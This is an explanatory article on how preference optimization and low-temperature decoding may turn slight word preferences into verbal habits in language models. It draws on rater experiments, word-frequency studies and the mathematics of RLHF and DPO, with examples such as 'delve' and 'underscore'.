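# How alignment training and decoding can turn slight word preferences into fixed verbal habits

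## What is the claim, and what would have to be true for it to hold?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, overuse certain words. The best-known English examples are "delve", "intricate" and "nuanced". A verbal habit, or tic, is a word or phrase that a model uses far more often than people do, whatever the subject. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Verbal tics in frontier language models*, reserve the term for expressions that are only weakly tied to what the passage needs, since a technical term may recur for good reason. One explanation of these habits holds that they can form without anyone strongly preferring the words. Training and text generation raise the probability of whichever of several near-synonyms is already slightly favored, until the model uses it habitually.

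A sentence that begins "In this chapter we will" can continue with "delve into" or "explore" with little change of meaning. A slot is a place like this, where a model chooses among near-synonyms. If the model gave "delve into" a probability of 60% and "explore" 40%, no reader would notice anything odd, but many would notice a 95/5 split repeated over thousands of documents. These figures are illustrative, and later sections use the same pair of words in their calculations.

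### Probabilities, odds and temperature

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. As Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook, describe the process, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, draws one according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and starts again. ("Delve into" takes more than one token, but the choice falls at the first of them, so it does little harm to treat the phrase as a unit.)

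Log-odds are better than percentages for following a lead as it grows, because percentages can't go past 100. The odds of "delve into" against "explore" are 60 to 40, or 1.5, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of 1.5, about 0.41. Log-odds are zero for a tie, positive when "delve into" leads, and negative when "explore" leads. They also relate directly to the network's output. The network produces a raw score for each token, and the log-odds between two tokens are the difference between their scores.

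Decoding, the step that turns probabilities into a choice of word, usually has a setting called temperature, T. The software divides every score by T before computing probabilities, which also divides the log-odds by T. A T below 1 favours words that already lead. In Jurafsky and Martin's four-word example, the top word's share rises from 44% at T = 1 to 59% at T = 0.5 and 95% at T = 0.1. For the invented pair, T = 0.5 doubles the log-odds to 0.81, and "delve into" goes from 60% to 69%. In the limit of T = 0, known as greedy decoding, the software always picks the leading word, however small its lead. Jurafsky and Martin advise against greedy decoding for most purposes because it produces generic, repetitive text, which is roughly the complaint about verbal habits.

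### Where a model gets its probabilities

A model acquires its probabilities in stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next token in a very large amount of text, mostly from the web. The result is called a base model. Developers then train the base model on example answers, which is called instruction tuning or supervised fine-tuning. The next stage, preference optimization, uses prompts that each have two answers, one of which a person or another model has marked as better. Training raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one. The textbook counts a fourth stage, reinforcement learning on problems with checkable solutions such as mathematics, but the claim about near-synonyms depends on the preference stage. A tuned model is one that has gone through both supervised fine-tuning and preference optimization.

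Preference optimization has two main forms. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses a reward model, a second network that developers fit to human comparisons so that it gives any answer a single score. The usual fitting rule, which the RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* traces to a 1952 paper by Bradley and Terry, makes the difference between two answers' scores equal to the log-odds that a rater picks one over the other. If raters chose the "delve into" version of an otherwise identical answer 55 times in 100, the difference in scores would be the logarithm of 55/45, about 0.2. The score combines everything that sways a rater, including helpfulness, honesty and word choice. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains on the comparisons themselves.

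In their standard form, both methods penalize the model for moving away from its starting point, the reference model. The regularization strength, β, sets the weight of that penalty. When β is small, even a small reward can move the model far from the reference.

### The three links

The amplification claim is that one word starts with a slight lead over its near-synonyms, training enlarges the lead, and low-temperature decoding enlarges it again. Juzek and Ward (2025) state the first two steps most clearly in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*. They suppose that evaluators have a preference for certain words "so slight that it has obscured this very link" between feedback and vocabulary, and that scaling up entrenches the preference. Decoding gets less attention. Their earlier paper, *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024), mentions temperature only among "other factors",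 at the end of a list of possible causes.

A slight preference can become a habit only if it favors the same word in most of the places where that word would fit. If "delve into" were slightly more likely than "explore" in half of those places and slightly less likely in the other half, amplification would make each sentence more predictable but leave the overall count of both words about the same.

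Raters judge whole answers, often hundreds of words long, so one verb has almost no effect on their judgment. For training to enlarge the lead of "delve into", the slight advantage of answers containing it has to remain after averaging over everything else that made one answer better than another. This is possible in principle because preference datasets are large, but only if the word and raters' approval go together consistently.

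Decoding strengthens a word preference only if the software runs below T = 1 and training has left a preference that can still grow. The web page *Generative AI mode collapse*, a short summary of how tuned models lose variety, describes tuned models whose output is much the same at every temperature. If that is true where the preferred words appear, decoding adds little, because training has already fixed the habits.

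A small lead can also increase a word's use only so much. In the 60/40 pair, the leading word already fills 60% of its slots, so filling all of them would increase its use by two thirds. Some measured increases are far larger. "Nuanced" was more than eighty times as frequent in the tuned Llama model that Juzek and Ward tested in 2025 as in its base model, though its starting count was very low. Larger increases are possible when many words compete for the same slots. If the leader among twenty near-synonyms fills 6% of the slots and the others about 5% each, filling every slot would multiply the leader's use about seventeen times. But a word that rises eighty-fold by winning slots must have started with about 1% of them, and a word with so small a share is rarely the leader. A small lead therefore cannot explain these cases by itself. Either training raised the word from behind, or the tuned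 model writes more sentences that have a place for such a word.

### Sharpening and tilting

The claim is ambiguous about where a word's slight lead comes from. The base model may have picked it up from ordinary text, and training may then exaggerate it by multiplying the existing log-odds by a factor above one, which is called sharpening. Or the lead may come from the reward, because raters or the reward model score answers with that word slightly higher. Training then adds a term to the log-odds, which is called tilting. Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie (2026) separate the two in *Beyond Distribution Sharpening*, a study of mathematical reasoning, but the same algebra applies to vocabulary. Sharpening raises the base model's probabilities to a power, while tilting multiplies them by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward divided by β. A training run can do both, as in one of the settings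 they examine.

Applied to the invented pair, with a sharpening factor of 3 and a tilt of 1 chosen only for illustration, the operations give these shares for "delve into":

| What training does to the log-odds | After training | After decoding at T = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves them alone | 60% | 69% |
| Sharpens: multiplies by 3 | 77% | 92% |
| Tilts: adds 1 toward "delve into" | 80% | 94% |
| Tilts: adds 1 toward "explore" | 36% | 23% |

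The sharpened model and the model tilted toward "delve into" end up almost indistinguishable, so we can't tell from the tuned model's output which operation produced it. The two operations do differ in the bottom row. Sharpening multiplies by a positive factor, which never changes a number's sign, so it keeps the base model's ranking of words. Tilting adds a term, which can change the sign and move a lower-ranked word ahead. Low-temperature decoding only sharpens, so it will enlarge a reversal that training has made but cannot produce one.

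The two versions therefore need different tests. If sharpening is the cause, anyone with access to the base model can predict the tics, because they are the words it already ranks first in their slots. Sharpening cannot explain a word that is less likely than an alternative in the base model but dominates in the tuned one. If tilting is the cause, the base model's ranking is a poor guide to the tics, and the evidence has to come from the rewards or the raters.

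The theory of preference optimization favours tilting over sharpening. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) derives RLHF as an exponential tilt of the starting model toward better-rated outputs, assuming the reward model scores quality correctly. Under this derivation, two words with equal reward keep the log-odds they had before training. If the slight preference comes from the base model, something else must explain why training would sharpen it. One possible explanation is that reinforcement learning tends to reinforce answers that were already likely, as found in analyses cited by Mittal and colleagues.

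Em dashes are a real but imperfect example. *The Last Fingerprint* (2026) counted 0.49 em dashes per 1,000 words in the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, none in the tuned version, and 10.62 in OpenAI's GPT-4.1, and concluded that RLHF determines the outcome. A writer can usually use a comma, colon or full stop instead of a dash, and at one dash in two thousand words, the dash was most likely the less probable choice nearly everywhere in the base model's text. Sharpening alone would make it rarer still, so Llama's drop to zero fits either version of the claim. GPT-4.1's rate is harder to explain by sharpening if its base model also used few dashes, but OpenAI has not released that base model.

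OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces one of its models' verbal habits to a reward used in training. Successive GPT-5 models took to mentioning goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. OpenAI compared outputs for the same task with and without the creature words. In 76.2% of the datasets it audited, a reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality scored the outputs with creatures higher. It is unclear whether this preference was slight, because OpenAI refers both to "many small incentives" and to "particularly high rewards" for creature metaphors. The case shows that a reward can start a verbal habit, but not how small the reward can be.

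### What the rival explanations predict

A model's verbal habits could have three main explanations other than amplification. Raters may strongly prefer the words, the training text may already be full of them, or the model may copy them from other models' output.

If the habit came from a strong preference, raters given two versions of one answer would choose the one with the favoured words by a wide margin. The amplification claim needs only something like the 52.4% to 47.6% split that Juzek and Ward recorded in 2025. A strong preference would also produce the habit after light training, with a large β and at T = 1, because a large reward gap needs no amplification.

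If the style of the training text were the cause, the base model would use the words about as often as the tuned model does when writing the same kind of document, and preference optimization would add little. If amplification were the cause, the words would become more frequent during preference optimization. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026), which studies an overused rhetorical construction, partly attributes it to the copywriting, motivational posts and landing pages in web text, but calls this explanation plausible and unmeasured. For single words, the evidence leans against the training text as the cause. Juzek and Ward found in 2024 that ChatGPT used them far more often than scientific abstracts, news text and Wikipedia did. However, they could not inspect the actual training data, and their samples leave out the example answers used in supervised training. If those answers overused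 the words, the model's use of them would jump before preference optimization began.

If models pick up verbal habits by copying, a model trained on another model's output should acquire that model's particular phrases, including ones that neither its own base model nor its own raters favour. Models trained only on text from before chatbots should lack those phrases. Teacher models do repeat phrases that a student could copy. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026), which tries to identify the "teacher" model whose output a "student" model learned from, found "Let's solve this step by step" in 66 of 200 responses by the teacher Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

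Copying can also contribute to amplification, which makes the two hard to separate in practice. OpenAI found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin" in the supervised training data for GPT-5.5. That model never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 had.

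## How strong are the habits, and how slight are the preferences behind them?

The clearest measurements come from scientific writing. PubMed, the US National Library of Medicine's database of biomedical papers, holds millions of abstracts from before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. In their 2024 study, Juzek and Ward searched 26.7 million of them for words whose rise had no explanation except chatbots. They found about 7,300 words that were significantly more frequent in early 2024 than in 2020. Starting with the steepest increases, they removed words that events or new research explained, such as "omicron", until they had 50 unexplained ones. They then had GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, summarize 10,000 abstracts from 2020 and write new abstracts from its summaries. Of the 50 words, 21 were also significantly more common in GPT-3.5's abstracts than in the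 originals. Juzek and Ward call these the focal words. The list counts inflected forms separately, so "delve", "delves", "delved" and "delving" take up four places.

"Delves" rose most, nearly seventyfold, from 0.21 to 14.38 occurrences per million words. "Underscores" went from 4.5 to 45 and "intricate" from 6 to 44, while "aligns", at the bottom of the list, nearly quadrupled. These figures understate the model's habit because they mix abstracts that a model wrote or edited with abstracts written without one. In GPT-3.5's own abstracts, "delves" occurred 183 times per million words, about 570 times its rate in PubMed over all years. Some focal words, though, are hardly habits by this test. GPT-3.5 used "surpasses" 4 times per million words, compared with once for biomedical authors and 11 times for authors on the preprint server arXiv.

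The habits involve few words. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) tracked 14,484 lemmas, or dictionary forms, in scientific writing. After 2022, 796 of them surged and 199 declined, among them plain words such as "good" and "happen".

Outside science, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of Verbal Tics in Large Language Models*, gave 10,000 prompts in English and in Chinese to eight models current in March 2026 and collected 160,000 responses. Their Verbal Tic Index is a weighted sum of four measures: the share of responses with at least one phrase from a list of known tics (weight 0.3), flattery and stock sympathy (0.3), limited vocabulary (0.2) and repeated phrases (0.2). Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest, at 0.590, and DeepSeek V3.2 lowest, at 0.295. By their count, tics made up 12.3% of Gemini's tokens and 5.2% of those of Anthropic's Claude Opus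 4.7. The tic rate ranged from 0.09 for translation to 0.55 for emotional support, and it roughly doubled over a conversation of 20 turns.

The index fits the amplification claim only loosely. Its most common English entries are "Absolutely!" and "That's a great question!", and the main alternative to either is writing nothing rather than a near-synonym. "Delve" is nearly as common. Wu and colleagues chose the weights to match human judgments, so some agreement between the index and readers' impressions is built in. They give no score for human writers, so the index ranks the models but doesn't show how far any of them departs from human writing.

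### How quickly the favourites change

The strongest habit on record, the overuse of "delve", has already disappeared from newer models. In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) asked successive OpenAI models to polish, improve or clarify human-written texts, and they have since extended the study to newer models. For 7,182 arXiv abstracts from 2019 to 2022, they counted how many contained a given word before and after revision. They then computed an odds ratio, which is the odds that a revised abstract contains the word divided by the odds that an original does. Its logarithm resembles the log-odds between two words in a slot, except that zero here means the model uses the word in as many texts as people do. To illustrate, the last column below converts the ratios into percentages by assuming that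 one in a thousand original abstracts contains "delve".

| Model | Odds ratio for "delve" | Logarithm | Revised abstracts containing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 380 | 5.9 | 28% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 100 | 4.6 | 9% |
| GPT-4o | 40 | 3.7 | 4% |
| GPT-5 | 0.7 | −0.4 | 0.07% |

GPT-5 uses "delve" less than people do, and in its revisions it no longer overuses most of the other words that were typical of earlier models.

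Other words went the opposite way for a time. When Juzek and Ward repeated their test with GPT-4o-mini, a smaller version of GPT-4o, they got these rates per million words:

| Word | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o-mini | PubMed, all years |
|---|---|---|---|
| delves | 183 | 23 | 0.3 |
| showcases | 29 | 4 | 1 |
| intricate | 163 | 316 | 6 |
| emphasizing | 138 | 368 | 10 |
| underscoring | 10 | 314 | 3 |
| underscore | 18 | 1,365 | 8 |

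Counting "underscores" as well, GPT-4o-mini used forms of the verb about 2,700 times per million words, or roughly once in every two 200-word abstracts. Juzek and Ward caution that part of the difference may come from their method, since GPT-4o-mini worked from summaries written by GPT-3.5. They also mention deliberate intervention and raters tiring of the words as possible causes.

A small preference, amplified by training, would produce swings like these. Suppose "delve" beat "explore" because raters very slightly preferred it. If a new group of raters very slightly preferred "explore", the sign of the log-odds would reverse, and training would enlarge the new gap as it had the first. Some words would become much rarer between versions and others much more common, even though the two groups' tastes differed only slightly.

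Two details fit this account less well. First, "emphasizing" and "underscoring" both became more common, although they are near-synonyms that fill the same slot at the end of a sentence ("..., underscoring the need for further research"). If training only shifted probability within slots, one should have gained at the other's expense, unless both replaced a third word such as "highlighting". The simpler explanation is that GPT-4o-mini wrote more clauses of that kind. Second, most of the signature words returned to normal rates together in GPT-5. Small, independent leads between words should flip one at a time and in both directions, so the joint change suggests a common cause, such as a change in the training data or a deliberate correction.

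If words gained their lead by accident, the favoured words should also differ between companies, since each has its own data and raters. *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026) found little sign of that in five models, whose favoured Korean words varied more with release year than with maker. EXAONE 3.5, a Korean model from December 2024, used the verb for "emphasize" in 53% of its drafts and the verb for "contribute" in 72%, compared with 35% and 77% for OpenAI's 2024 model. Both verbs belong to a group that became less common in Korean abstracts in 2026. Five models are too few to prove a pattern, as the study notes. If the pattern is real, something the companies share has to explain it, perhaps similar training text, similar raters, or one model's output used to train another.

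"Goblin" is the only such habit whose correction a developer has described in detail. OpenAI found that the word's use in ChatGPT had risen 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. The "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of uses of "goblin", so the word was almost 80 times as common per response there as elsewhere. The company retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured creature words, and filtered out training examples that contained them. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, so the company also added an instruction to the prompt of Codex, its coding agent, to limit mentions of creatures.

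The evidence that OpenAI intervened to reduce "delve" is indirect. The company acknowledged in April 2024 that its models overused certain words, and Yakura and colleagues write that it "reacted", but they show only the word's decline.

Published papers can't be used to date the correction, because authors could drop the word too. Geng and Trotta (2025), in *Human-LLM Coevolution*, found that "delve" began to fall in arXiv abstracts soon after people pointed it out in early 2024, while "significant", which ChatGPT also favours, kept rising. They suggest that authors were selecting and editing the model's output. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026), a study of papers at the main conference on human-computer interaction, attributes a similar spike and fall to a single generation of models, because some marker words declined and others did not. That evidence is weak, because authors who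 avoided only the notorious words would produce the same pattern. The timing does not separate the two causes either, since free users of ChatGPT moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o in May 2024, within weeks of the public mockery. Direct tests do show that the models themselves changed, and *Beyond Via* (2026) likewise found that newer models had stopped using "delve" and "intricate".

Most of the vocabulary did not change this fast. In *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, only 71 words rose and then dropped, compared with 796 that surged. "Delve" is among the 71 and has the worst reputation of any word. Deliberate correction therefore seems the better explanation for "delve" and for GPT-5's general return to normal. No developer would have wanted the jump in "underscore", so it must have come from training itself. Neither case shows how strong the original preference was. A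 developer that finds the reward behind a habit can remove it whether it is large or small.

### What raters chose

Juzek and Ward have run two experiments on whether people prefer text containing these words. In the 2024 study, they had GPT-3.5 rewrite PubMed abstracts in two versions, one with at least three focal words and one with none. They recruited 201 people from India to judge five such pairs each, among other material. After exclusions, 607 ratings remained, about 20 per pair. The raters slightly preferred the versions without focal words, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.174).

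In half of the 30 pairs, the focal-word version had "delve" in its first sentence. Raters chose the other version about 58% of the time in those pairs, a significant difference. In the remaining pairs, they favored the focal-word version by less than two percentage points, which was well within chance. Juzek and Ward suspect that some raters already associated "delve" with chatbots. They also blame their method, because forcing GPT-3.5 to include certain words produced clumsy sentences. In one abstract on spinal injuries, the findings "surpass previous knowledge and highlight the advancements in comprehending" the topic.

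The study was also too small to reliably detect the effect it tested for. Detecting a true preference of 52.4% with the usual 80% chance of success takes about 3,400 independent ratings, more than five times as many as the study had.

The 2025 experiment corrected several of these faults. Juzek and Ward reduced 50 PubMed abstracts to keywords and had the tuned version of Llama 3.2 write 500 new abstracts from each set. They discarded any text outside 90 to 110 words and any that contained one of 21 notorious words, including "delve", which left 8,710. They scored each remaining text by how many words it contained that tuned Llama uses more than base Llama does, giving more weight to words with a steeper increase. For each set of keywords, they paired the highest-scoring text with the lowest-scoring one, and they kept the 30 pairs with the widest gaps, matched for length. The high-scoring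 texts averaged 7.2 and the low-scoring ones 1.7. Llama chose all the words freely, so neither version had forced vocabulary.

Juzek and Ward recruited 400 people from countries in the Global South where English is widely used, 90% of them in Africa, because companies often hire feedback workers there. Each participant judged 20 of the pairs and completed five checks on attention and language. The researchers dropped 187 participants, most of them for failing the attention checks, and kept 4,039 ratings, about 135 per pair. Participants chose the version rich in the favoured words 52.4% of the time.

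Juzek and Ward call the 52.4% preference highly significant (p < 0.01), but the test behind that p-value treats every rating as independent, although all the ratings came from about 213 people judging the same 30 pairs. They also fitted a mixed model, which allows for differences among people and among pairs. It gives the same 52.4%, with a z-score of 33.2, but that score compares the share with zero rather than with 50%, which would mean no preference. A z-score of 33.2 implies a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so 52.4% is only one and a half standard errors above 50%. By that calculation, the data are compatible with a preference of 55% and also with none. The pairs varied with a standard deviation of nearly 8 points, three times the average lead over 50%.

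Raters chose the richer version only 46.6% of the time when it contained "nuanced", against 54.5% in the remaining pairs. Together with the overall rate, these figures imply that about eight of the 30 pairs contained the word. "Nuanced" had the largest increase of any word between base and tuned Llama, so one occurrence adds 8.3 points to a text's score, and these pairs had the widest score gaps. Juzek and Ward had not planned to examine single words and want more data before they draw a conclusion, but they think "nuanced" may have stood out to raters as "delve" had. If so, raters turned against both of the most conspicuous words when researchers asked them, and any earlier preference for those words would have to date from before people learned to recognize them.

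Taken at face value, 52.4% corresponds to log-odds of about 0.1. The logarithm for "delve" in GPT-3.5's revisions was 5.9, about sixty times as large. The first figure measures a choice between whole abstracts and the second a rate of use, and the 2025 raters never saw "delve", so the comparison gives only a rough idea of how much training would have to enlarge a preference for the amplification claim to hold. The ratio would be larger still for any one word's contribution to the preference.

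### What those choices leave open

Each of the 30 pairs matched the highest-scoring abstract with the lowest-scoring one out of as many as 500, because Juzek and Ward expected random pairs to need an extraordinary number of ratings. In ordinary preference data, the two answers differ much less in these words and much more in everything else, so the true preference for the words would usually be smaller than 2.4 points.

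The scores also cover hundreds of words at once, and a preference for the whole set is not evidence of a preference for any one word in it. "Radar" counted toward the score because several source abstracts were about radar. Isolating the effect of "underscore" would require showing raters two texts that differ only in that word. Two texts by the same model may also differ in ways other than length and topic. An abstract with more of these words may have smoother sentence structure or a more confident ending, and raters may have responded to that. Juzek and Ward looked through the pairs for such patterns and found none, but they do not rule them out.

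It is hard to generalize from Juzek and Ward's experiment to real feedback workers. They guess that models overuse certain words because tired, badly paid raters skim and take those words as a sign of quality. But their experiment paid about $15 an hour, warned participants who went too fast, and excluded nearly half of them. The exclusions made the data cleaner, but if their guess is right, they also removed the raters who would rely on vocabulary the most.

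The timing of the rater experiment is also a problem. By 2025 the participants had been exposed to ChatGPT's vocabulary for more than two years, and people pick up words from chatbots. Yakura and colleagues had 496 people play a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that consistently used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" rather than "cup". After three minutes of unrelated puzzles and a round of describing new pictures, participants preferred the chatbot's word on 63% of trials. A single session produced a stronger preference than the 52.4% in the rater experiment. A slight preference for Llama's words in 2025 could therefore just as easily be a result of the habit as its cause, and no new experiment can measure what the raters whose choices shaped the first ChatGPT preferred at the time.

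### An earlier case: lists and bold type

Earlier research had shown small formatting preferences growing during training, and Juzek and Ward cite it in support of their hypothesis. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) first examined about 50,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between two models' answers. Exclamation marks appeared in 18.5% of the preferred answers and 15.8% of the rejected ones. Preferred answers were also longer, at 192 words against 160. GPT-4, which many developers use as a judge in place of people, had stronger preferences. Given 200 pairs of answers that differed only in bold type, it chose the bold version 89.5% of the time.

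They then deliberately created a preference for lists. They took a set of 71,600 comparisons, deleted every answer that contained a list, and trained a reward model on the rest. It chose the version with a list 51% of the time, close to chance. They then added comparisons in which the version with a list always won. When these made up 0.14% of the data (about 100 comparisons), the reward model chose lists 71.5% of the time. At 0.7% (about 500), it chose them 77.5% of the time.

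Models trained against such reward models picked up the formatting. Llama 3 8B, which already favored bold type and lists, used more of both after a round of DPO, even when the reward model had been trained on none of the planted examples. In further tests on a version of Llama with milder formatting habits, formatting increased more under methods in which the model writes new answers during training and the reward model scores them. Zhang and colleagues generated the test answers at T = 1, so low-temperature decoding did not contribute to the increase.

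The experiment shows that a handful of comparisons can create a strong preference in a reward model. But those comparisons were unanimous, and the deletions had removed any that might have contradicted them. A word that wins 52.4% of the time also loses 47.6% of the time, and a reward model that fits those results correctly will give it an edge of 0.1. More comparisons would make that estimate more precise without making the edge bigger. The formatting result therefore applies well to a word that appears rarely and nearly always in the better answer, but poorly to a word that raters like very slightly everywhere.

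Later work found that reward models can exaggerate human preferences by themselves. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compared the choices of reward models and people on answers that differed in one unwanted trait. The gap between models and people was widest for vagueness and jargon, where it exceeded 50%. Jargon is the trait closest to the words at issue here. If reward models treat elaborate vocabulary as they treat jargon, a 52 to 48 split among people could become a much stronger preference in the reward model. The reward model's score for each word is therefore more informative about the preference that shapes training than a survey of raters.

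Developers have since acted on some of these biases, with mixed results. *One Bias After Another* (2026) lengthened correct answers to mathematics questions without changing their content. An older reward model scored the longer versions higher, while some of the newest ones had overcorrected and scored them lower, much as GPT-5 came to use "delve" less often than people do. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), which cites 2024 work by Eisenstein and colleagues on how RLHF magnifies a slight bias toward long answers, argues that correcting one bias diverts training toward others. Words may replace one another in the same way, which would fit the fall of "delve" and the rise of "underscore" in GPT-4o-mini, but this is still a guess.

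## How does preference optimization turn a small reward gap into a large gap in probability?

In Juzek and Ward's 2025 experiment, raters chose the abstract richer in Llama's favourite words 52.4% of the time. That may be chance, but if the preference is real, the standard theory of preference optimization predicts exactly how far training should push a model toward the richer version, given the regularization strength, β. At β = 1, training should barely shift the model. At β = 0.01, a value some developers use, the model should choose the richer version over the other nearly every time.

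### From votes to probabilities

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the chance that a rater prefers answer A, with score r_A, to answer B, with score r_B, is

exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)).

The gap between the two scores equals the log-odds of the vote, so a 52.4% preference gives a reward gap of ln(0.524/0.476), or about 0.096, while a 90% preference gives a gap of about 2.2. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) shows that a reward model fitted to the true distribution of comparisons recovers the true rewards. In theory, then, a slight preference stays slight in the reward model.

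The next stage trains the language model to maximize

average reward − β × KL(tuned model ‖ reference model).

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. For each answer the tuned model writes, one divides the answer's probability under the tuned model by its probability under the reference model and takes the logarithm. The KL divergence is the average of these logarithms. It is zero if the two models are identical and positive otherwise.

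Suppose the reference model splits a slot evenly between "delve into" and "explore", the reward gap is 0.096 in favour of "delve into", and β is 0.1. Raising the share of "delve into" from 50% to 72% adds 0.021 to the average reward and 0.010 to the penalty, for a net gain of 0.011. At 95%, the added reward is 0.043 but the penalty is 0.049, which is worse than staying at 50%. The best share is 72%, where a slight further increase would raise the reward and the penalty by the same amount.

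The same trade-off has a general solution. In the ideal tuned model, the probability of each answer is

reference probability × exp(reward / β), divided by a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one.

The training objective can be rearranged into a constant minus β times the KL divergence between the tuned model and this ideal distribution. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the objective is highest when the model matches that distribution.

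Dividing the ideal probability of one word by that of another removes the constant. Taking logarithms then gives an identity that GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, state for any two answers:

new log-odds = reference log-odds + reward gap / β.

Training tilts the odds between two words by multiplying them by the odds of the vote raised to the power 1/β. A vote of 52.4 to 47.6 has odds of 1.10. At β = 0.1 the multiplier is 1.10 to the tenth power, about 2.6, and at β = 0.01 it is 1.10 to the hundredth power, about 15,000 (using the unrounded odds).

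DPO aims at the same optimum. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced the method, starts from the ideal distribution and solves for the reward. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) sets out the steps. The reward of an answer equals β times the logarithm of its tuned probability over its reference probability, plus a constant. Substituting this into the Bradley–Terry model makes the predicted vote depend on β times the change in the log-odds between the two answers since the reference model. Training adjusts the model to fit the predicted votes to the recorded ones. If A won 52.4% of the time, the best fit comes when β times the change is 0.096, so the log-odds again change by the reward gap divided by β.

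### Working the numbers

The table applies the identity to the 52.4% preference. Its last column accounts for the raters having compared whole abstracts of about 105 words. If five independent word choices contributed equally to the preference, each would have a reward gap of only 0.019.

| β | Whole gap on one word, from 50% | Whole gap on one word, from 60% | A fifth of the gap, from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
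| 1 | 52% | 62% | 50.5% |
| 0.1 | 72% | 80% | 55% |
| 0.05 | 87% | 91% | 59% |
| 0.01 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 87% |

At β = 0.1, the usual textbook setting, a whole-abstract preference of this size does not produce a verbal habit. Each preferred word goes from 50% to 55% of its slots, which nobody would notice. These five small shifts multiply together, so the richer abstract as a whole still becomes 2.6 times as likely relative to the plainer one. If the same preference were spread over twenty word choices instead of five, even β = 0.01 would move each word only to about 62%.

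Recorded habits are much larger. The log odds ratio for "delve" in GPT-3.5's revisions was 5.9. Producing that shift in one round would require a β of about 0.016 if "delve" accounted for the whole 0.096 gap, or about 0.003 if it accounted for a fifth of it. Both values are rough because the odds ratio is based on counts of documents rather than slots.

Preference optimization can also make a word overtake one that the reference model favoured. GX-Chen and colleagues point out that two answers end up equally likely when the reward gap equals β times the reference model's log-odds against the better-rewarded one. A word that starts with 40% of its slots and has a reward gap of 0.096 in its favour therefore overtakes its rival once β falls below about 0.24. They tested this kind of prediction on an artificial vocabulary of 100 tokens. One group of tokens had a reward of 1.0 and another a reward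 of 0.75, but the reference model made the second group's best token nearly seven times as likely as the first group's. By the formula, the order should reverse at β = 0.132, and in the simulation it reversed between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10.

All these numbers describe the end point of training, which a slight preference takes a long time to reach. When DPO begins, the push on the log-odds between two answers is proportional to how far the share of comparisons the preferred answer wins is from 50%, so a 52.4% preference pushes about a twentieth as hard as a unanimous one. The push is also proportional to β. A smaller β therefore slows training at the same learning rate, and it also sets a more distant target. A run that stops after one or two passes through the data may end well short of the figures in the table. If one version won every comparison, DPO would have no finite target and would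 keep raising that version's odds for as long as training lasted.

The identity applies equally to errors in the reward. Suppose a preference dataset contains 1,000 comparisons in which only one of the two answers uses a certain word, and raters have no preference about that word. Sampling error alone would typically put the estimated reward gap about 0.06 away from zero. At β = 0.01, a gap of 0.06 in the word's favour raises its probability from 50% to 99.8%. This example exaggerates the danger because a real reward model doesn't learn a separate score for each word, but a habit could still begin without anyone having even a slight preference. The Korean study found similar favourite words across companies, which is evidence against this origin.

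### What β do developers use?

Published values of β for DPO run from about 0.1 down to 0.01. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) describes its setup as standard and uses β = 0.1 for two passes through the data. *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues, 2026) compares 0.01, 0.02 and 0.04 on five sizes of Qwen3, a family of open models from Alibaba. When trained on the preference data for Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, every size had its best average score across eleven benchmarks at 0.01. Since that was the lowest value tested, the best setting may be lower still. Training on another preference dataset, UltraFeedback, changed the best β for four of the five sizes. None of the benchmarks measured vocabulary.

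The Allen Institute's *Tulu 3* (2024) settled on β = 5 after trying several methods, and *Olmo 3* (2025) kept that value. The penalty is much weaker than it looks because both recipes use a variant of DPO, which *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) explains. Standard DPO adds up the changes in log-probability over all the tokens of an answer, while the variant divides that sum by the answer's length. For two answers of 500 tokens each, β = 5 in the variant is equivalent to β = 0.01 in standard DPO, and for two answers of 100 tokens each, it is equivalent to 0.05. A given reward gap therefore produces a larger tilt in long answers than in short ones, although raters probably care less about one word when there is more to read.

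The way Olmo 3 builds its preference data may matter more for vocabulary than its β. Its developers pair a completion with a deliberately worse one because they think the quality difference within a pair carries the useful signal. If the better and worse answers come from different models, any word the better model uses more often will appear more often in the preferred answers. Suppose that when only one answer in a pair contains a certain word, that answer is preferred two times in three. This corresponds to a reward gap of 0.69, seven times the gap from Juzek and Ward's raters. The word may account for only part of the reward gap that the model learns, because the answers also differ in other ways. But this large preference could arise without any rater liking the word.

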